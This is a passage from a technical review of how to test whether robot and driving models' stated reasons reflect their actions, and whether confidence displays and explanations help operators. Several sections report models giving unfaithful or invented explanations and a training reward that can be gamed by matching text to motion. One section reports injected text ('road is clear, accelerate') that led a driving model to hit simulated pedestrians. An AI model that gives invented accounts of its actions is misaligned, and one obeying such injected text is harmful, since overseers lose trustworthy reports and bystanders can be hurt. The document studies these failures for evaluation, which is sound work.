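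The researchers call the link between the model's stated reasons and its driving inconclusive, and this comparison can't settle the question. The six groups average only about 33 samples each, and nobody changed the reasons to see whether the driving changed too. Training may also have taught the model to steer better from the same text, in which case the text could still affect the driving.

### Five checks and the Pinocchio critic

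In their main experiment, Foutter and colleagues had a driving model write a scene description, a justification and a named manoeuvre, in that order, before its trajectory. This structure allows five checks. The table shows the share of about 20,000 German driving scenes that passed each check after each of three kinds of training.

| Check | Example of a failure | Trajectory reward | Expert-reasons reward | Pinocchio reward |
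|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture to description | The text mentions a fallen tree that isn't there | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Description to justification | The next lane is occupied, but the justification relies on it being free | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Justification to manoeuvre | The text argues for stopping and names a lane change | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Manoeuvre to trajectory | The text names a lane change, and the car stays in its lane | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
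| Justification to trajectory | The text calls for slowing down, and the car speeds up | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| All five | | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |

Pinocchio, a small vision-language model used as a critic, estimates how likely each step is to be consistent with an earlier one. Its 40,000 training records included ordinary reasons, the driving model's own output and reasons with deliberate contradictions. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the records, and on a sample of 100, its labels matched the majority view of four people in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy on new records was 87%.

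During reinforcement learning, the driving model earned a higher reward when its trajectory was close to the expert's and Pinocchio rated its reasons as consistent. The paper reports gains in faithfulness of 4% and 18%, but these are percentage-point increases in consistency, from 57.5% and 43.4% to 61.4%. The trajectory error was just under 4% larger than with the trajectory reward alone.

Gemini also scored the finished models, so the Pinocchio model had been indirectly trained to do well on Gemini's scoring. Human scores of the final reasons would be stronger evidence.

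Foutter and colleagues prove that a model that is faithful in their strict sense would pass all five checks, given a perfect judge. They point out that a model can also pass without being faithful. A network can compute its trajectory directly from the picture and write a matching explanation alongside it. Training with Pinocchio could even improve such explanations, because a model can earn the reward by changing either its text or its movement to make the two match.

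### Four tests for an evaluator

To find out what caused a movement, an evaluator has to change something and run the robot again, or ask it questions that could expose an invented answer.

| Test | Result that counts against the stated reason | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the reason | The movement stays the same, or meaningless text changes it just as much | The text may drive the movement and still omit other causes |
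| Remove the object that the reason cites | The movement stays the same, or the text still mentions the object | The object may matter while the text has no effect |
| Ask the same question in different words | The answers contradict each other | An invented answer can be perfectly stable |
| Ask about an event that did not happen | The robot explains the event | The robot may know what happened and still invent the reason |

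A bad result isn't always conclusive either. If the arm still makes the detour without the box, a second obstacle may have been enough to cause it. If editing the text changes nothing, the text doesn't control the movement, but the box may still have caused the detour.

### Editing the reasons of driving models

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasons given by ORION and two versions of Alpamayo in a driving simulator. ORION looked best when judged by consistency alone. Its stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed matched its driving 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scene and the distance, while Alpamayo 1.5's match rate fell as low as 13% in one case.

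The edits reversed that ranking. The researchers took a text that had once made ORION brake and inserted it at every step of a drive on an empty road. This shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated shortened it by 0.85 metres, so the text affected ORION's driving, but not through its meaning.

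Alpamayo 1.5 changed its driving plans in line with the text. A false mention of a pedestrian shortened the distance it planned to travel over two seconds by 0.35 metres, and a false mention of a car shortened it by 0.39 metres. An instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. In a continuous drive, the false mention of a car left it 20 metres behind where it would normally have been after about six seconds. The older Alpamayo R1 reacted a third to a fifth as strongly.

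If a model's text controls the car, false text can cause a crash. When the researchers inserted "road is clear, accelerate", Alpamayo 1.5 hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped for a car blocking the lane. The simulator looked unlike Alpamayo's training data, so the model probably relied more on its text than it would on a real road.

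An evaluator can apply the same method to another robot:

1. Save the picture, the instruction, the model version and the random seed, since many VLAs start each movement from random noise.
2. Reinsert the model's own text and confirm that the movement stays the same. In all 24 of Nguyen and colleagues' checks, it did.
3. Insert a text with a different meaning, such as "tray 2 is empty".
4. Insert the original words in random order.
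5. Repeat this over many scenes, and compare the effect of the new meaning with the effect of the scrambled words.

### Editing the reasons of robot arms

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested such edits on DeepThinkVLA, which writes new reasons before every ten steps of arm movement. In 100 simulated runs, the model succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 89% with corrected text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. Reversing the stated action, for instance from "grasp" to "release", also gave 91%. None of these differences was significant, although a test of this size could have missed an effect of up to about 10 points.

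Editing the text changed the gripper's commands in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases, but the changes didn't match the text's meaning. In a larger set of runs, only 9% of stated intentions to grasp or release were accompanied by the matching finger movement. Another 15% were accompanied by the opposite movement, and the rest by none. A lack of movement isn't necessarily a mismatch, because the arm may need more than ten steps to reach the object. When the fingers did move, they moved as stated only about 38% of the time.

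Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, got a different result from the same model by swapping object names. They used ten tasks that share one scene, so the robot can't tell from the picture which task to do.

| Instruction | Reasons | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
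| Object names swapped | Correct | 59.3% |

When the robot was given a wrong instruction, correct reasons raised its success rate by 47.8 percentage points, with gains on all ten tasks. The correct text was the only input that still named the right object, so its meaning must have guided the arm. In three other sets of tasks, where the scene revealed more of the goal, swapping the names in the reasons lowered success by only 3 to 6 points.

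DeepThinkVLA's text can therefore affect which object the robot chooses while having little effect on how the robot grips it. An evaluator who finds that one kind of statement affects the movement shouldn't assume that other kinds do, or that the same statement would in a different task.

*Fast ECoT* (2025) applies another edit to simulated arm tasks, cutting the reasons short after each step and measuring how much the movement changes. A large change shows that the missing text mattered, but ORION's scrambled words suggest that the meaning of the text may not have mattered.

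### Changing the scene or the question

Foutter and colleagues tested how models respond when objects are added to a scene instead of removed. They used an image generator to put hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 driving scenes, then had Gemini judge each model's reasons and trajectory. The Pinocchio model's reasons and trajectory both responded correctly to the hazard, and the reasons explained the trajectory, in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The paper reports this as a 1.6-fold gain, but the percentages correspond to about five scenes and three, too few to rule out chance.

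When scored separately, the Pinocchio model's trajectory suited the hazard in 31.8% of scenes (about 21) and its reasons did in 18.2% (about 12). In at least nine scenes, then, the car reacted suitably but its text did not adequately explain the hazard, so asking the car why it had braked would have produced a wrong answer.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) supplies reference trajectories for modified scenes, so an evaluator can check whether a movement changes correctly, not just whether it changes. The paper also reports that training for driving lowered VLAs' scores on questions about causes by 2 to 34 percentage points, compared with general models built on the same language model. A general model may therefore explain the scene better, but it didn't drive the car and has no access to the computation that made the car brake.

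*Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of changing the images with the effect of rewording the question. The eight models tested answered questions about videos or followed routes and instructions, but none controlled a robot's movements. The share of claims that the images supported fell by 18.2 points when the images changed and by 3.1 when only the wording did. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models rely on what they see. But the share would also fall if a model kept describing an object that was no longer there, so an evaluator should read the new reasons as well as score them.

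Tests that reword the instruction should include a version that reverses its meaning. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) told the VLA π0.5 not to do a task, and it completed the task in 29 of 30 runs. If such a robot later explained that it was following the instruction, the explanation would be false even when its movement matched the instruction.

The closest evidence on whether a robot will explain events that did not happen is how often driving models describe objects that aren't there. In scenes with a pedestrian in the lane, Nguyen and colleagues found invented objects in 50% to 72% of ORION's texts and 17% to 21% of Alpamayo's, depending on the distance. An evaluator in the bolt cell could ask, "Why did you stop at 10:15?" when the arm had not stopped. The robot should answer that the record shows no stop. The test should mix false events with real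 ones, because otherwise a robot that denied every event would pass.

### Reading the network's internal features

Researchers can also examine a VLA's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, instead of its text. Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations during one task and wrote them into the network while it processed a different scene and instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the arm followed the path of the recorded task. A real UR10e arm did the same in 44 of 52 runs with the recorded activations and in none of 49 runs without them.

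The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres. The real arm went to the object's old position in all 50 runs with the recorded activations, and to the new position without them. The activations came from two layers near the end of the network, which apparently represented a target location rather than an object to look for. "It was reaching for the red block" would be a poor description of what those layers compute, even though the robot as a whole can find a block that has moved.

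Reading a fact from a robot's activations doesn't show that the robot used it. Simple classifiers called probes could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy, even where changing the instruction hardly affected behaviour. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) adds that probes don't provide a common set of features for comparing different models. It instead uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a long list of features that people can try to name, with only a few active at a time.

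These lists can also leave out something important. One kind of autoencoder captured over 95% of the variation in π0.5's activations, but when Grant and colleagues ran the robot on the reconstructed activations, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The autoencoder had averaged over the steps of the movement and lost the difference between approaching an object and handling it.

Changing one of the robot's internal features and watching what the robot does gives a more convincing explanation. Grant and colleagues cite studies that altered an arm's speed, lifting height or choice of object this way. A developer could report, for example, that switching off one feature stopped the arm from releasing the bolt in 18 of 20 reruns. Predicting failures requires less understanding, since a detector such as SAFE can use internal features without anyone knowing what they represent.

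### Imperfect reasons as clues to a fault

A robot's stated reason can help someone repair it even if that reason isn't the real one. Karnik and colleagues describe a scene in which Alpamayo planned to move left around a nonexistent stopped vehicle and failed to mention a stop sign. A developer who reads this knows to check how the model recognises vehicles and signs, and wouldn't know that from the trajectory alone.

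Their method, TRUST, uses such errors while the car is driving. A separate model estimates whether the unfinished text will be correct and, if not, steers the choice of the next words. This raised the share of correct reasons from 75.9% to 90.0%. In 300 difficult simulated drives, collisions fell from 46 to 32, but the change across all 888 drives was not significant.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, found the opposite fault in a robot arm. Its written plan was usually right, but its movement didn't always follow the plan. For instance, it grasped the cream cheese when the plan was to grasp the soup. Comparing the plan with the result shows that the fault is in the execution, whether or not the plan influenced the movement.

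Their remedy also uses the plan to choose the robot's movement. The robot samples several movements and simulates their results, and a vision-language model picks the one whose result best matches the plan. The robot can then truthfully report that it chose this movement because the predicted result matched "pick up the soup". This doesn't explain why the network wrote that plan.

A clue still needs testing before anyone acts on it. With TRUST, DeepThinkVLA's statements about whether it was holding an object went from 69.3% correct to 90.2%, but its success rate barely changed, from 78.9% to 78.3%. A developer who assumed those false statements caused the failed grasps would have corrected the statements without reducing the failures.

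### When there is no faithful answer

If nobody has tested a stated reason, the interface should not present it as the cause of the robot's action. It can still show the reason, labelled according to the evidence for it.

| Evidence | What the interface can say about the detour |
|---|---|
| Only the model's text | "Before moving, the model wrote that a box was in the way. Nobody has tested whether this affected the route." |
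| The text matches the picture and the movement | "The picture shows a box on tray 2. It may not be why the arm went around." |
| Reruns of this movement without the box | "Without the box, the arm went straight in 19 of 20 reruns." |
| Reruns in which the box made no difference | "The arm also goes around when tray 2 is empty. The cause is unknown." |

The wording matters most when the evidence conflicts. If the model wrote that a box was in the way but the picture shows an empty tray, the interface should report both without reconciling them. A language model asked for a smooth summary may remove the detail that would have led the technician to the fault.

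"The cause is unknown" applies only to the part of the decision that the network made. The interface can still use the decision record to explain why the gate let the arm move. For the network's part, it should offer to send the picture, text, model version and random seed to a developer who can rerun the movement. If the unexplained movement brought the arm close to a person, the arm should stay stopped until that developer finds the cause.

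## Whether confidence displays and explanations help operators

An operator can see a calibrated confidence value and a faithful explanation and still approve a robot's choice of the wrong bolt. A developer has to compare the decisions people make with and without each one to find out whether it helps. Asking people whether they like the interface is easier, but in several studies their ratings didn't match how well they performed.

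### Appropriate reliance

An operator relies on a robot appropriately by following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as accepting a wrong output, or delegating a decision when doing so is undesirable. Over-reliance is a behavior, distinct from the feeling of trust. Under-reliance is the opposite error of overruling a system that is right.

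Suppose two operators each review 100 proposals from the arm, of which 80 are right. The job uses only two bolt sizes, so overruling a wrong proposal always gives the right bolt.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the arm, out of 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Proposals followed | 80 | 80 |
| Right proposals followed, out of 80 | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong proposals followed, out of 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Right bolts at the end | 92 | 68 |

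Operator B follows 80% of the right proposals and 80% of the wrong ones, and gets fewer bolts right than the arm would have alone. The two operators do not differ in average trust or in the number of proposals they follow.

In tests of AI assistance, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that as users' trust rose, over-reliance increased (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78) and under-reliance decreased (−0.74 to −0.90). An interface that only raises average trust will therefore tend to replace under-reliance with over-reliance.

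### Confidence values next to advice

Early evidence from aviation suggested that confidence displays help operators. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a motion simulator, using a program that helped them detect and handle icing. Half the pilots knew only the program's overall reliability, while the others saw its continually updated confidence. The second group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, estimated the program's accuracy more precisely, and was more likely to reverse an initial response that wasn't working.

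Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found less benefit from showing a model's confidence. They asked 72 online participants to guess whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000. Participants answered first, then saw information from the model, and then chose between their own answer and the model's. Seeing the model's confidence made them choose its answer more often when that confidence was above 80%, but made little difference at most lower levels. It did not significantly change their final accuracy.

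The likely reason is that the same cases were hard for both people and the model. The model was right 75% of the time and people 65%, and people were less accurate at every confidence level, so they gained nothing by relying on their own judgment when the model's confidence was low. In the bolt cell, a low confidence value also helps only if the operator has information the arm lacks, such as what the job sheet specifies.

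A display can also make people agree with a system less often without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged answers reduced people's acceptance but did not improve their accuracy. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that low AI confidence reduced agreement in breast cancer diagnosis and made the diagnosis take longer. The extra time is worthwhile only if people use it to find errors.

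### Confidence displays on robots

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested displays on people operating a real robot arm. The 25 participants steered the arm with a joystick while it inferred which object they wanted and helped them move towards it. One display drew a box around the inferred target, and another drew boxes around all the objects and showed a confidence value for each. Two spoken versions gave similar information.

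All four displays increased the share of time in which the arm's inferred target was correct. They also reduced how often the inference changed, which the researchers used as a measure of people's corrections. The four displays did not differ significantly, so adding confidence values had no measurable benefit over showing only the target.

People's preferences were a poor guide to this. In the shelf-stocking task, 52% preferred the display with all the confidence values. In a more cluttered sorting task, only 16% did, and 48% preferred the single box. Trust rose significantly only with the single box in the sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7.

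A confidence report can also help people decide how much control to give the robot. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), participants gave the robot more control over tasks for which it reported high confidence. But they sometimes left it on automatic for tasks it had rated "bad" or "very bad", so an on-screen warning can't replace a gate that stops the robot.

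*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 101 online participants how confident they were that robots would succeed at 16 household tasks. Participants saw different combinations of success rates and descriptions of likely failures before watching a video of the attempt. Only the estimated success rate for the task itself significantly improved their predictions, which were right 61.9% of the time when they saw it.

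That result is still weak, because the robots' average success rate was about 66%, so always predicting success would have been slightly more accurate. The scoring may explain part of this, because it counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure. Descriptions of the likely failure did not improve predictions, although 63% of participants called them useful. The descriptions may help in other ways, such as warning someone to be ready to catch a vase.

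Beyond the user study that Derner cites, there is little evidence that people prefer a robot that attempts a task over one that refuses. Their preference probably depends on the robot's chance of success and on what it could damage. Sheidlower's participants were more comfortable with a robot in their home when its success rate was higher, and one described an estimate below 70% as "iffy". Another person, who watched a real arm put soup cans on a shelf, worried that a dropped can would damage a tile floor. Neither study shows that letting the robot try leads to better outcomes.

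### Numbers that people misread

In *Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 26 people crossed a virtual street in front of a driverless car. In half the trials, a screen on the car read "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of 90% or 20%. Nobody had explained the number to them. Seven took it as the car's certainty and six as its accuracy in detecting them, but four thought it was the battery level.

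Even the first two readings could lead to different decisions. A car can have 90% confidence that it has detected a pedestrian but much lower confidence that the pedestrian wants to cross. One participant said they would cross at 90% and wait at 20%.

Participants felt safer when the car displayed high confidence, even though it braked the same way at both confidence values and always stopped. Because it always stopped, the experiment does not show whether the display would keep people from stepping in front of a car that failed to stop.

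An interface can prevent some misreadings by stating what a confidence number refers to. "85" next to a picture of a bolt could be a size, a stock count or a battery level. "M6 is the right size in about 85 of 100 cases like this" is longer, but the operator can check it against experience.

### Explanations after a failure

The best evidence that explanations help operators comes from cases where a robot has already stopped and needs someone to fix the problem. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, showed 70 online participants animated images of a simulated robot that failed to move an object to a kitchen counter. Participants had to name the cause of the failure and choose a remedy, first without an explanation and then, in four of the five groups, with one.

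The shortest explanation named only the failed action, such as not finding the object. Others added the reason ("because the object is hidden from view"), the last successful step, or both. Explanations that gave the reason improved both diagnosis and the choice of remedy significantly more than no explanation did. In the paper's analysis, giving the reason accounted for about 17% of the variation in how much people's diagnoses improved. Explanations with both the reason and the last successful step did best overall and were especially useful for internal faults that weren't visible in the images.

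Explanations could easily improve scores on the diagnosis test, because a sentence that gives the reason nearly states the answer. The scripted explanations were also all correct. In a second study with 41 people, a neural network wrote the explanations. They improved diagnosis about as much as the scripted ones, but the gain in choosing a remedy fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The network gave the right explanation in about 82% of test cases, averaged over ten trained versions.

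### Explanations of a recommendation

Explanations have a weaker record of helping people judge whether a robot's recommended action is right. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, although their confidence rose. They had been told the AI was right about 76% of the time, so most would probably have done better by always following it.

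Winikoff compared full explanations, shorter contrastive explanations and no explanation. The 104 online participants read six scenarios about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 out of 5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. Neither kind of explanation led to significantly more trust than no explanation.

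In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less sure that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation. Participants preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full explanations in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two.

Winikoff's participants never had to follow or overrule the systems, which were trustworthy throughout. The higher trust that came with contrastive explanations was therefore deserved in this test, but the same explanations might also make a bad action look reasonable. The trust ratings were also unstable, and Winikoff excluded 27 of 131 participants because their answers to a short and a long set of trust questions differed too much.

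An explanation can also make people agree more with a program's answers, whether those answers are right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues note that this happened in an earlier study by Lai and Tan, in which people tried to detect deception with a program's help. Final accuracy still rose, because the program was right 87% of the time and people alone only 51%. An operator who often knows better than the robot would approve more of its errors with such an explanation. In Zhang and colleagues' own test, a chart of the reasons behind each prediction had no measurable effect on reliance, but only nine people saw it.

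People may also trust a robot's account over a person's. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), participants tended to side with a family healthcare robot when it contradicted someone's memory, and most often assumed the person had forgotten or overlooked something. If a shift leader remembers answering "M5" and the robot reports "M6", an inspector should open the decision record before deciding which of them is wrong.

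The content of an explanation matters. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with an AI and found that the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether they switched to its answer, and that the quality of the explanation substantially changed this effect. It also cites research in which explanations helped when they showed where the AI might fail. For example, "Thread too dark to measure, size taken from yesterday's job sheet" gives an operator something to check, unlike "M6 best matches the task."

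### Alarms that people ignore

If five out of six alarms are false, as in the earlier failure detector example, an operator who ignores every alarm will be right most of the time. Fewer and better-timed alarms may help this operator more than a longer message would.

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, tested this with 20 people, mostly novices, who supervised a real four-legged Spot robot as it explored outdoors. They also had to check the robot's labels for detected objects, so they couldn't watch the robot all the time. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts from fixed rules, and one with alerts from a learned policy. The fixed rules raised an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The learned policy tended to raise an alert when the robot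 was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to help.

| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload, out of 100 | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |
| Usefulness of the alerts | – | 5.21 | 5.29 |

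Based on these averages, the learned policy reduced unsuccessful alerts from about nine per session under the fixed rules to about four, while successful alerts fell from about eight to about seven. The gains in area and workload were significant, but the differences in trust and perceived usefulness were not, so a developer who had asked only for those two ratings would have missed the improvement.

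An alert can be justified and still fail, because the operator may ignore it or give poor help. To measure ignored alerts, a developer has to know which alerts were justified.

### Judging first, or seeing only the evidence

A common remedy for over-reliance is to have people answer before they see the robot's choice. This gives them a reason to look at the evidence, but it can make them stick to a wrong answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence people had in their first answer reduced their odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%.

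That is a problem when confident people are wrong. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices were about as confident in their interventions as experts (7.0 and 6.8 on average), yet in some scenarios they did worse than the robot would have alone. Zhang and colleagues had everyone answer first, so their experiment can't show whether answering first helped. An operator also has time to answer first while an arm holds still, but not while a part is slipping.

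Another remedy is to show the operator the evidence without the robot's guess, as in the safer version of the Austin school-bus request. The operator is then not tempted to agree with the robot, but loses the information in its guess. If the robot is right in 95% of cases and a person looking at the same picture is right in 85%, hiding the robot's answer will cause more errors unless someone compares the two answers afterwards. Software can easily make this comparison and send only the disagreements to a second person.

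Teaching people what the system can and can't do may help them use a confidence display. In *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*, Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn found that adding such guidance to uncertainty displays made people better at relying on their own judgment when they should, and somewhat improved their joint results with the system.

### Who was in charge of a real robot

| Setting | Studies and participants |
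|---|---|
| In charge of a real robot | Belsare and colleagues (25), Jiang and colleagues (20) |
| Flight simulator or virtual reality | McGuirl and Sarter (30), Luo and colleagues (26) |
| Online, with videos or images of a robot | Sheidlower and colleagues (101), Das and colleagues (70 and 41) |
| Online, with written scenarios or no robot | Winikoff (104), Zhang and colleagues (72 and 9) |

The two studies with real robots support showing the robot's goal and sending fewer, better-timed alerts. Neither study deliberately made the robot confident and wrong to test whether people would catch the error, so the main evidence on over-reliance comes from people advised by software on a screen. Someone clicking through videos at home has no production line to keep running and no risk of injury, and might check more or less carefully than a technician would.

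### A test plan for an operator interface

A site can run its own test before adopting an interface. The plan below is for the bolt cell, where the operator approves or rejects the arm's proposals.

1. **Participants:** Recruit 24 technicians who will do the job, and let them practise first. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), people missed more of the corrections a robot needed in the first half of the experiment than in the second.
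2. **Versions:** Compare a picture with the arm's proposal, the same with a confidence value, and the same with a confidence value and an explanation. Every technician uses all three, in varying order.
3. **Seeded errors:** Give each technician 20 proposals per version, five of them wrong. Include errors with high confidence and errors with a plausible but false explanation. Use test products, and replay anything that could injure someone on a screen with the arm switched off.
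4. **Time limit:** Use the limit that applies at work, and add a second task such as checking labels.
5. **Rare errors:** Add a longer session with perhaps two errors in 200 proposals, because people who see an error in every fourth proposal stay more alert than they would on an ordinary day.

This gives 120 wrong proposals per version. If a display reduces the share that technicians approve from 40% to 20%, about 80 per version are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a reduction from 40% to 30% would require about 350 per version. Both figures assume independent decisions, so the numbers needed will be somewhat higher when each technician makes several decisions.

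| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Wrong proposals approved, divided by all wrong proposals |
| Under-reliance | Right proposals rejected, divided by all right proposals |
| Cost | Final outcomes weighted by the loss matrix, compared with the arm working alone |
| Time | Median time to answer, and the share of answers that miss the limit |
| Alarms | Shares of true and false alarms that people act on, early and late in the session |
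| Understanding | What technicians think the number means, in their own words |
| Workload and trust | Questionnaires with no answer selected in advance |

The result in the last row may be unreliable. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, 206 of 556 follow-up questionnaires had all six workload answers at the midpoint, where they started, so many people may not have changed them.

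The site should weigh the results by how often the arm errs at work, not in the test. Suppose a new display reduces over-reliance from 40% to 20% but raises under-reliance from 5% to 15%. If 20 of every 1,000 proposals at work are wrong, technicians would approve 4 wrong bolts instead of 8, but reject 147 right ones instead of 49. The display is worth adopting only if approving a wrong bolt costs more than about 25 times as much as rejecting a right one.
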